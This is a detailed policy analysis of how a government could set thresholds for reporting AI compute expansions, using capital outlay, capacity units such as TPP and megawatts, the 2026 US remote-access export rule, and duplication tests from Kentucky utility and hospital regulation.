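Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the Memphis site, had cost about $32,200 per H100-equivalent as of June 2026, which allows a rough conversion from spending to computing capacity. At that rate, $3 billion buys about 93,000 H100-equivalents, which running at 40 percent of peak could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month. The smaller company's $20 million buys about 620, which would need almost 13 years for the same run. The rule would therefore require a report on the smaller cluster, which hardly matters, and exempt the larger one.

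The larger company could also spend its whole yearly budget on 50 clusters of $3 billion each, with a combined capacity about four times that of Colossus 2 in June 2026, and would not have to report any of them. South Central Bell avoided certificates in the same way in the 1970s.

Another weakness of a relative test is that the threshold depends heavily on the base. At its early 2026 pace, Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on compute, so a 2 percent threshold would be roughly $360 million. If the rule instead used the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on data centers through 2045, the threshold would be about $17.9 billion. With either base, the threshold rises as the company grows.

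A share of revenue or spending is still the right measure of financial strain. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Lenders and financial regulators have good reason to watch that ratio, but it is little help in judging whether a particular cluster could support a dangerous training run.

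The main objection to a fixed sum is that it would make the largest companies report routine projects. But a company's budget limits how many reports it would have to file. With a threshold of $1 billion, a company that commits $150 billion in a year would file at most 150 notices. That is a modest amount of paperwork for a company of this size if each notice is short.

### Who has bought the chips?

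A test that counts only purchases would often miss the developer. On June 9, 2026, Broadcom (2026), which designs AI chips, announced a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The platform's first deal provides $35 billion for more than 1 gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. The platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for customers that include OpenAI.

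Tech Times explains that a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold these assets, buys the chips and related equipment and leases the capacity to Anthropic, so Anthropic does not borrow the $35 billion itself. According to Quartz (2026), the chips will go to sites run by Fluidstack, a data center company, and Broadcom backs the senior part of the debt. The chips' owner, the site operator and the AI developer are therefore three different companies.

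Under a purchase-only test, the special-purpose company would report $35 billion and Anthropic would report nothing. The government would learn about the purchase, but the company filing the report would have no particular reason to know what Anthropic planned to train on the chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarizes reporting by Fortune, describes another deal with the same structure, worth $63 billion, from October 2026.

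Kentucky's approach to outside funding would widen this gap. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Application of Hardin County Water District No. 1 for a Declaratory Order* (2019) concerned 17 projects on the water system at Fort Knox, an army base. The federal government was the customer and had already paid for the work as originally planned. The Commission exempted 16 of the projects because they would neither strain the district's finances nor raise other customers' bills. It did not exempt a treatment plant whose estimated cost had risen from $4.8 million to between $8 million and $13 million, because the government had not agreed to fund the increase.

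That is sensible if the aim is to protect the district and its other customers. The same reasoning could exempt everyone if applied to AI compute, because the company that owns the chips could argue that its customer covers the cost, and the customer could argue that it has bought nothing. A rule for AI should therefore count the developer's lease as outlay by the developer, whoever owns the chips. The owner can also file, as long as both reports identify the same equipment so that the agency doesn't count it twice.

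### What to count

Chips and networking equipment should count in full, even when they go into an existing building. Otherwise a company could replace a site's chips with much faster ones and report only the cost of the installation work. Buildings and cooling should count when the company commits to them for AI use. Including them makes the figure easier to take from a budget, but an expansion on a new site then reaches the threshold sooner than one that puts the same chips in an old building.

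Power equipment should count only if the company building or renting the capacity pays for it. Kentucky's largest utilities plan to spend $2.798 billion on two 645-megawatt gas-fired generating units to meet expected data center demand, according to News From The States. That is about $2.2 million per megawatt, roughly 6 percent of what Colossus 2 cost per megawatt of IT power. The cost is on the utilities' books, and they already needed the Commission's approval to build. Little would be lost by leaving it out of an AI company's report.

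For leases and cloud contracts, the best figure is the total that the company must pay even if it never uses the capacity. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $252.5 billion over seven to ten years, based on amounts that Reuters found in the company's confidential prospectus. Of the Google deal, the prospectus says, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". Such a commitment has much the same effect as buying the capacity, though an accountant might not call it capital spending. The prospectus also listed about $161.2 billion of largely non-cancelable leases for Broadcom-related equipment.

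The rule should count the whole commitment at once, because companies spread payments over many years. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026) describes a schedule that releases the June financing over several years. A test based on each year's payments would treat one large project as several smaller ones. When the Kentucky Public Service Commission set the $100 million limit in 2020, it warned Kentucky Utilities not to avoid the limit by dividing projects into "interdependent subparts or isolated yearly amounts".

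Cancelable contracts are harder to value. If Anthropic gave 90 days' notice today on its rental from Musk's company, it would owe about $3.75 billion, while the total through May 2029 is nearly $45 billion. Later agreements raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A rule can use the smaller, binding amount to decide whether a company must report, and require the report to state the larger amount too. Here the smaller amount would exceed a $1 billion threshold.

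Options and reservations should not count until the company has to pay. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, on top of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Estimates of Anthropic's future spending have varied partly because journalists counted different things. Reuters reported at least $518 billion in September, and MarketWatch reported up to $807 billion in October. International Business Times UK points out that MarketWatch's figure mixed firm commitments with possible spending on different terms. New deals also explain some of the difference, but companies using their own definitions could report similarly incompatible figures.

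Guarantees should not count toward the total. In the $63 billion deal, Broadcom could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying and the equipment sold for too little. This guarantee creates a large financial risk, but it adds no computing capacity beyond what the lease already covers.

A rule also needs to cover cost increases. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *PSC Staff Opinion 2010-024* (2010) advises that the final cost determines whether a project qualifies for the state's $500,000 exemption, and that a water district relies on an estimate at its own risk. In the May 2026 warehouse case, the Commission asked for notice only if the cost at least doubled. That would be too loose for AI compute, because a project estimated at $900 million could grow to nearly $1.8 billion without notice. A better rule would require notice as soon as the company's commitments pass the threshold.

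### How chip prices change the threshold

The amount of computing that a fixed sum buys varies. The June 2026 platform's first deal works out at no more than $35 million per megawatt, and Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in the same month works out at about $38 million. The figures are not fully comparable, because the first is based on financing for chips and related equipment, while the second is based on the estimated capital cost of a whole site, divided by its IT power. Together they suggest that a $1 billion threshold currently corresponds to somewhat under 30 megawatts. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, $1 billion buys about 31,000 H100-equivalents.

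At that one site, the cost of computing has been fairly stable. It was about $32,700 per H100-equivalent for the first phase in October 2025, and Epoch AI's projection for February 2027 implies about $31,800. Larger changes are likely when a new generation of chips arrives. If the cost fell by 30 percent a year, which is an assumption for illustration, then after three years $1 billion would buy

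31,000 ÷ 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 90,000 H100-equivalents.

If the cost of computing capacity fell to about a third of today's level, a cluster just below the spending threshold would have almost three times the capacity of one just below it today. A cluster at the capacity threshold in Biden's executive order would cost $1.1 billion instead of about $3.3 billion. A chip shortage would raise costs, so companies would have to report smaller clusters.

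Legislators often raise fixed sums with inflation, but that would make this problem worse. Consumer prices usually rise while computing gets cheaper, so the dollar threshold would go up when it should come down. Even an unchanged sum would exempt larger and larger clusters. Kentucky's $500,000 figure for water projects, which dates back to at least 2005 and was still in the statute in 2025, according to FindLaw, exempts smaller and smaller projects because construction becomes more expensive.

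A better method is to choose the capacity that the government wants to know about and calculate the sum from it:

threshold in dollars = capacity × current cost per unit of capacity.

The agency could repeat the calculation every year using published prices and the reports it receives. Some distortion would remain because companies pay different prices for similar computing. A company that designs its own chips, for example, probably pays less than one that buys from Nvidia. Some prices are also hard to interpret. Reuters reports that AMD, another chip designer, agreed to supply Anthropic with more than $20 billion of capacity and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. It is unclear how much of the $20 billion, if any, compensates AMD for its investment.

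### Using money as a first screen

Despite these problems, capital outlay is a good first test. A company's finance department already tracks what it has committed, and auditors check its annual accounts. An official can compare a contract's value with a threshold without knowing how the chips work or how the owner has connected them. Companies also commit money before the equipment arrives. Anthropic's partners announced the $63 billion deal on October 26, 2026, for equipment due from 2027.

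Audited accounts are of limited help, however, because auditors check a company's figures as a whole and don't certify the size of each cluster. Private companies also publish much less than those preparing to sell shares. Even Anthropic's public filing in October 2026 had the total of its compute commitments blacked out, according to International Business Times UK.

Linked deals create another difficulty. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) notes that many AI deals involve three or more interdependent companies, and that a chipmaker may invest in the developer that ends up using its chips. The article compares these deals with the network capacity swaps between companies during the telecom boom of the late 1990s. US securities regulators later alleged that one of those companies, Global Crossing, had failed to tell investors that some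 of its deals were reciprocal. The article focuses on investors, but an official reading a compute report would face the same problem. A report should therefore name the other parties to the deal, including lenders and suppliers that have invested in the developer.

A money test is most useful where the government wants early warning of large training runs. The fixed sum would determine which binding commitments require a notice, and the agency could ask about computing capacity afterward. With a threshold of $1 billion, the smallest reportable cluster at Colossus 2's cost could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months. Falling below the sum should not exempt a company from a separate threshold based on computing capacity, since cheap or second-hand chips can provide a great deal of it.

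A capital outlay test adds little for other purposes. Electricity planners can ask companies to report megawatts directly. An export-control agency would need a threshold so low that almost every AI company would have to file. This is because the minimum in the US rule of November 2026 is roughly 750 H100s, which would cost only about $24 million at Colossus 2's rate.

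## Scale as a test: units of computing power and adding up linked sites

A spending threshold catches different amounts of computing as prices change. A scale test avoids this by measuring capacity directly, much as Kentucky's statute uses the voltage and length of a power line. But computing capacity has no natural unit. Drafters have used chip counts, FLOP/s, megawatts, networking speed and total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. They also have to decide which sites and companies to add together, since an operator can split the same chips among several buildings.

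### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Hardware, whatever its speed | Sellers, customs officers, inspectors on site | Badly, because each new chip does more |
| FLOP/s | Peak speed at a stated precision | Anyone with the chip count and the maker's data sheet | The amount of computing stays fixed but gets cheaper and more common |
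| TPP | Peak speed times the length of the numbers | The same people | Like FLOP/s, but new low-precision features can raise it |
| Megawatts | Electricity the site can draw | The utility | The same power supports more computing with each generation |
| Networking speed | How fast machines exchange data | The operator, or an inspector with access to the network | Badly, because ordinary equipment catches up |

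A chip count is the easiest unit to explain and verify, but chips differ widely in computing power. An article in National Law Review (2026) gives a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100, 36,000 for its B200 and 54,000 for its B300, so a limit of 10,000 chips would allow more than three times as much TPP with B300s as with H100s.

FLOP/s and TPP both start from the chip count and multiply it by a figure from the manufacturer's data sheet. They differ in how they treat precision, the number of binary digits (bits) that a chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a chip can process them faster. The definition of TPP corrects for this:

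TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length.

The 2 in the formula for total processing performance (TPP) counts each multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition, as two operations. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. Exporters add up the TPPs of the chips in a shipment to get its aggregate TPP, according to the export regulations on CustomsMobile.

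Training runs fall well short of data-sheet speeds, but this matters little for a threshold based on those speeds, because two owners of the same hardware will report the same figure. An agency that wanted the speed actually achieved would have to examine each company's software.

A megawatt threshold needs a rule about power that a site generates for itself, because otherwise a site with its own gas turbines could look much smaller than it is. Pennsylvania's utility commission has issued a model tariff, a set of guidelines for how utilities should serve very large customers. Its threshold uses gross load, so on-site generation does not bring a customer below it (K&L Gates, *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers*, 2026).

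Networking speed has already failed once as a test for chips. The US export controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast computing with fast links, and Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for China. A year later the export-control agency BIS replaced the link speed test with a test of performance density, which is computing power relative to chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the new test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful. The US definition of a large cluster also included a networking speed, which BIS proposed to triple within a year. A rule can still require that the machines be able to work together on one job, but a fixed networking speed is a poor way to define that ability.

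### Converting between the units

Conversions need a reference chip and some assumptions. The table below assumes H100s with a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, without the speed gain from skipping zeros. Each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, twice its rated power, to allow for cooling, networking and the rest of the server. Training achieves 40 percent of the peak. For a 50-megawatt site, the steps are

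50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 35,700 chips

35,700 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

| Threshold | H100s | Power | Peak FLOP/s | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (export rule, November 2026) | 758 | 1.1 MW | 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
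| 26.9 million TPP (export rule of January 2025, never enforced) | 1,700 | 2.4 MW | 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 10 MW (export guidance, May 2025) | 7,100 | 10 MW | 7.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 50 MW (H.R. 9183) | 35,700 | 50 MW | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (Biden's executive order) | 101,000 | 140 MW | 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

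The 50-megawatt site would need about 82 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, compared with 29 for the cluster in the last row. H.R. 9183 addresses environmental harm, yet its threshold would identify more of the sites capable of a very large training run than the cluster threshold written for that purpose. At the low end, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The figures in the last column depend on the assumptions. If training achieved 20 percent of peak performance, the 50-megawatt site would reach about 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. At 60 percent, it would reach about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The figures also depend on the chips. Colossus 2 gets about 59,000 H100-equivalents from each 50 megawatts of IT power, partly because many of its chips are newer and partly because IT power excludes cooling.

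Replacing the H100 with the B200 changes the last row considerably. The B200's TPP of 36,000 corresponds to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If each chip again takes twice its rated power, or 2 kilowatts for the B200, then 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s requires about 44,400 chips and 89 megawatts. With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, so 22,200 chips and 44 megawatts are enough. With 4-bit numbers the figures fall to 11,100 chips and 22 megawatts.

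Biden's order did not specify the numerical precision at which to calculate computing power. The owner of 30,000 B200s could have calculated 6.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits and not reported the cluster, or 1.35 × 10<sup>20</sup> at 8 bits and reported it. This matters in practice because some developers already do much of their training with 8-bit numbers. A count of total operations has the same weakness, because the same cluster will reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in half the time at 8 bits if training achieves the same share of peak performance.

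TPP mostly solves this problem but has a smaller one. The B300's TPP is 50 percent higher than the B200's because Nvidia made its 4-bit arithmetic faster, though the two chips' 16-bit speeds are about the same. A company using B300s therefore reaches a TPP limit with about a third less 16-bit capacity than one using B200s. Whether that is unfair depends on how much the faster 4-bit arithmetic helps. At present it helps more with running models than with training them.

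As chips improve, a fixed limit in FLOP/s or TPP covers more companies, while a limit in megawatts allows more computing. With B200s, a 50-megawatt site could complete about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, more than 1.5 times as much as with H100s.

A rule about training runs would probably work best if companies reported the model and number of their chips and the agency converted these into computing power. The agency would publish a table of each chip's speed at one stated precision and add new chips as they come out. Companies could then use the table to check whether they are above the threshold.

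### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US law already contains a scale test that adds up computing power across sites. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments. It is a licensing rule and therefore demands more than a report, but a reporting rule could borrow its definitions of size, site and customer.

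The rule deals with rented computing power. Since October 2023, the United States has required a license to send advanced AI chips to a company based in China, even when the chips go to a third country. Most of the industry believed Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in data centers outside China. National Law Review reports that demand for the chips then rose in neighboring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers.

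Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, "covered companies" access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Here, "covered companies" means companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply.

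The test measures the computing capacity available to covered companies, not the size of the data center. A site with 100,000 chips and no covered customers needs no license under this part of the rule. Data centers in the United States are also not covered, because their chips were never exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, although the same rental in Thailand would be well over the limit.

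WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the January 2025 export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have let a customer receive each year without a license. The threshold is also far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look more closely at a data center. With 758 H100s, a developer would need about four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The limit makes more sense because BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can run a finished model on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

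The limit applies to one data center or to several "linked data centers". BIS counts sites as linked whether the connection is physical or digital, if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes such sites as a single pooled resource.

The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, BIS would require a license if a data center served a customer from an unrestricted country that was training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. The data center's supplier must therefore learn something about what the data center's customers do for others. The condition about providing models is especially broad, because many AI developers sell access to their models through resellers and may not know every final user.

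#### Knowing the customer

BIS expects a supplier to obtain the data center's records of its customer checks. The records must cover whether covered persons own or control any customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

This presumption is useful for a reporting rule too. Without it, a supplier facing confidentiality agreements like those in Malaysia could comply most easily by not asking who the tenants are. Under the US rule, an operator that keeps its tenants' identities secret may be unable to buy more chips.

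If a data center starts giving covered companies access above the limit after delivery, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. Whoever holds the chips must get the license, even if that company had no part in the original sale. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn their customers of this requirement in writing, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

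#### The exemption and the transition

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made.

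An exemption based on use is harder to enforce than one based on size. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and a supplier can't see the difference. The word "exclusively" helps in principle, but BIS will depend on the data center to learn that the use has changed.

The scope of the exemption is also unclear because, as Katten found, the rule's introduction conflicts with its operative text. The operative text excludes recommender systems from the license requirement, but part of the introduction suggests that data centers serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license.

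The same 90 days apply to other existing arrangements. A data center that was already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, or it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose, although the agency seems to mean the 12 million TPP limit. A drafter could avoid this doubt by repeating the TPP limit instead of writing "significant".

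#### A monthly report on chips abroad

Another part of the rule more closely resembles an ordinary report on compute expansions. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up with prohibited users. Exports to recipients based in the United States, or with a US parent, are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

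BIS will therefore receive regular data on American companies' expansions in Malaysia, even though the federal government has no similar report on their much larger expansions at home. The form would be easy to copy because it requires information that sellers already have on their invoices, without requiring anyone to disclose what they plan to train.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A customer who rents computing power does not receive the hardware. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS explained, in words quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider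 is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its powers to cover remote access. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed new powers. BIS now describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls".

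BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

BIS has its strongest legal case when a supplier ships chips. US export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item, and a supplier that knows its chips will serve a Chinese company is at least exporting something. The case is weaker when a data center signs a new customer without moving any chips. It is weakest for arrangements that predate the rule, where WilmerHale finds that BIS has not identified which prohibition the new licenses would provide relief from.

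BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule, which covers exports "for an entity" based in China, already applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past arrangements "contestable", and Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything. BIS has a reasonable case where a Chinese company in effect bought the chips through an intermediary, but for ordinary cloud rentals its reading is hard to reconcile with the advice it gave in 2009 and 2014.

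BIS is accepting comments on this rule until 19 January 2027. Whatever happens to the rule, a government that wants reports on rented capacity would do better to ask the legislature for a law that explicitly covers renting it out. Export law could not support a general reporting requirement because it does not reach domestic customers who rent chips that stay in the country.

### Which sites count together

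A rule can group sites by distance, ownership or network. Pennsylvania's model tariff uses distance. It applies to a single customer at or above 50 megawatts and to several closely located customers that together reach 100 megawatts. Grouping by distance suits electricity planning because neighboring customers use the same lines even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The phrase "connected group" in H.R. 9183 could refer to any of the three. BIS's term "linked data centers" is more precise because BIS specifies what the link must do. Developers can spread a single training run over several sites, so a rule meant to warn of large training runs should be based on networks as well as distance.

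However, the BIS wording would cause problems in a general reporting rule. Cloud companies routinely connect their sites to balance traffic and keep backup copies. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition, linked sites must share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data, while Katten's summary uses *or*. Under Katten's version, two sites that only hold copies of each other's files might count as linked. This matters less under the export rule, which counts only the capacity that covered companies can use. In a rule that counted all capacity, a large cloud company's entire worldwide network could count as one data center, permanently above any threshold.

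A narrower definition would count sites together only if their chips can work on one job. But outsiders can't easily check whether they can, and operators can change whether they can. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. That is a legitimate way to comply with the export rule, but a company could make a similar separation on paper to stay below a reporting threshold. A drafter could borrow the presumption from BIS's customer checks, so that sites under the same control count together unless the company shows that they cannot run one job.

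### Which companies count together

The ultimate-parent test prevents a Chinese company from renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It requires knowing only which company is at the top of the corporate group and where that company has its headquarters, and both are usually easy to find. For a domestic reporting rule, the location hardly matters, but adding up everything under one parent does. BIS added up computing power this way in a 2025 program for trusted data center companies, which it has now rescinded. The program measured a company's computing power by the chips that "the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities" owned, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

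A test based only on ownership can miss companies that operate as one. US securities rules define an affiliate as a company that controls another, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it. Control means the power to direct management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. This definition would cover a company that owns 40 percent of another and has the right to appoint its management, which a majority-ownership test would miss. The definition is also less certain to apply, since people can disagree about who directs a joint venture with two equal owners.

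The November rule's license requirement refers to headquarters and ultimate parents, while its note on customer checks refers to "direct or indirect ownership or control", and the rule does not fully reconcile the two. National Law Review reports that BIS added the ownership and control language to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. Holland & Knight reads the note as extending the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes covered customers as including any company that persons in the listed countries own or control. A customer in Singapore with a Chinese minority investor might be covered under one reading but not another.

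Neither test connects a developer to an independent company that buys chips for it. The special-purpose company in Anthropic's June 2026 financing need not be Anthropic's subsidiary, and a lease does not usually give the tenant control over the landlord's management. A reporting rule should therefore use a control test for corporate groups and separately count the capacity each developer rents toward that developer's total.

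### Phases and tenants

A company that builds in stages could stay below a threshold at every stage. The simplest remedy is to count the yearly total, as the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance did. It allowed any number of shipments as long as the customer received no more than 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But the count would have restarted each January, so a customer that took the full allowance for three years would have had about 5,100 H100s.

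A running baseline is better, and the grid operator PJM has proposed one for electricity. PJM would keep a registry of sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, with a baseline for the service each already receives, and study any request for an increase (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026). Pennsylvania's model tariff likewise applies to load added by existing customers.

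For AI compute, the baseline could be the capacity in the company's last report. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A company that adds 4,000 in March, 4,000 in September and 4,000 the following February would report in February, when the total increase reaches 12,000. Its baseline would then rise by 12,000. Splitting the project into smaller stages would delay the report but not prevent it.

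BIS's introduction to the November rule leaves unclear whether to add up the computing power of different tenants at a shared site. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". Two unrelated Chinese companies with 500 H100s each would put a data center over the limit if BIS adds all covered customers together, but not if it counts them separately. Katten advises data centers to track the total for each customer group, which fits the second reading. A cautious operator would also track the combined total for all groups.

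BIS's older test, which sets the threshold at more than half of a data center's computing power, covers different cases. It catches a data center with 400 H100s that rents 250 to a Chinese company, even though this is far below the new limit of 12 million TPP. If a data center with 100,000 H100s rents 2,000 to the same company, it exceeds the new limit but isn't caught by the older test. As with spending, a share is a better measure of how much the supplier depends on the customer than of what the customer could do with the chips.

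Both tests apply to suppliers. A developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten data centers would have 7,000 chips, but no supplier would exceed the 12 million TPP limit unless the sites counted as linked. For a reporting rule, the developer is better placed to give the total, because it knows everything it rents. Operators could report each site's capacity and main tenants, and the agency could compare those reports with the developer's.

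The length of a rental matters as well. TPP is a rate, so a customer with access to 800 H100s for one day is above 12 million TPP, while a customer with 700 for a year is below it. At the same utilization, the second customer could do about 300 times as much computing. A report on rented capacity should include the start and end dates, and a rule could exempt rentals of a few days unless the number of chips is very large.

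## Duplication as a test

A regulator can measure the cost and size of an expansion on their own. A duplication test compares the expansion with existing capacity, so someone has to decide how much capacity is enough. Kentucky's courts have developed a usable definition of duplication for power plants and water systems, and American states have tried a similar test on hospitals for about 60 years. Their experience suggests that duplication should not determine which compute expansions a company must report, although one part of the test is worth keeping as a question for later.

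### What courts mean by wasteful duplication

Kentucky's definition comes from a dispute over rural electricity. A new cooperative wanted to build a 40-megawatt power plant and 597 miles of transmission lines to supply local cooperatives, which already bought their power from private utilities. Three of those utilities sued after the Public Service Commission approved the plan. Cullen's opinion in *Kentucky Utilities Co. v. Public Service Com'n* (1952) explains that an applicant must show both a need for the new facility and an absence of wasteful duplication. The two requirements would be identical if duplication meant only having more capacity than customers need, so the court gave the word three meanings:

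- an excess of capacity over need
- too much investment for the productivity or efficiency it brings
- an unnecessary number of physical properties, such as rights of way, poles and wires.

The court's example was a small plant that can no longer serve all its customers. A second small plant would create no excess capacity, but it could still be wasteful if one large plant could replace the old one and serve everyone more efficiently.

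Later authorities join the three meanings differently. The Court of Appeals of Kentucky (2011) listed them with "or", while the Kentucky Public Service Commission used "and" in an order of October 2025. The "or" fits the 1952 example better, because the second small plant is wasteful even though it creates no excess capacity.

The existing facility also has to be a real alternative. In a dispute over water supply, the Court of Appeals of Kentucky (1963) found no duplication, reasoning that one facility should be an adequate substitute for the other and reasonably available for present and future needs. Some duplication is also acceptable. In a case before the Court of Appeals of Kentucky (1959), the Commission had let the city of Newport build a water plant despite finding that neighboring Covington could supply the same water district.

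Today the applicant must show that it has thoroughly reviewed all reasonable alternatives, as the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026) restated in February. An option that costs more than another is not necessarily wasteful, and the demand forecast doesn't have to be certain as long as there is "a reasonable basis of anticipation".

The Commission applied these rules to data centers in the October 2025 order on two gas-fired generating units that Kentucky's largest utilities plan to build. The utilities expected 1,470 megawatts of load growth, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission. Byron Gary, a lawyer for groups that opposed the plan, told News From The States that this was "speculative load growth". After six rounds of staff questions and three days of hearings, the Commission approved the units, but WKMS (2025) reports that it expects the utilities not to build them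 if the growth fails to appear. In a settlement with some of the other parties, the utilities had also offered to update the Commission on their forecasts twice a year until 2032. Even with access to the companies' own figures, an experienced regulator could not fully settle whether the growth would appear.

### What happened when states tried it on hospitals

A certificate-of-need law requires a hospital to get the state's approval before it builds or expands facilities or buys certain equipment. New York passed the first in 1964. Congress pressed other states to follow in the 1970s, and by the end of the decade nearly all had. Congress stopped pressing them in 1986, but 35 states and the District of Columbia still had some form of the law in January 2024.

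Lawmakers had a plausible reason to worry about duplication. Insurers at the time generally paid hospitals whatever their care cost, so hospitals had little reason to economize and could compete by adding beds and equipment. Economists called this a "medical arms race".

Kentucky uses a spending minimum to limit the number of projects it reviews. The Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *Certificate of need expenditure minimums* sets it at $2,913,541, adjusted every July using a federal index of prices for business investment. The Cabinet also limits cost overruns. For projects of $500,000 or more, it can approve an increase of up to 25 percent without a new certificate of need.

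The first careful studies of certificate-of-need laws found that hospitals had changed what they bought. Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate of Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, estimated that the laws slowed the growth in beds but did not reduce total investment, as hospitals spent more on new services and equipment. One likely reason was that the laws concentrated on beds, so hospitals under pressure to expand did so in other ways. Salkever and Bice advised against extending review to all investment because officials would struggle to assess large numbers of small projects.

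AI companies have even more ways to substitute. If officials rejected a company's new cluster as redundant, the company could replace the chips in an old one, rent capacity, or build in another country.

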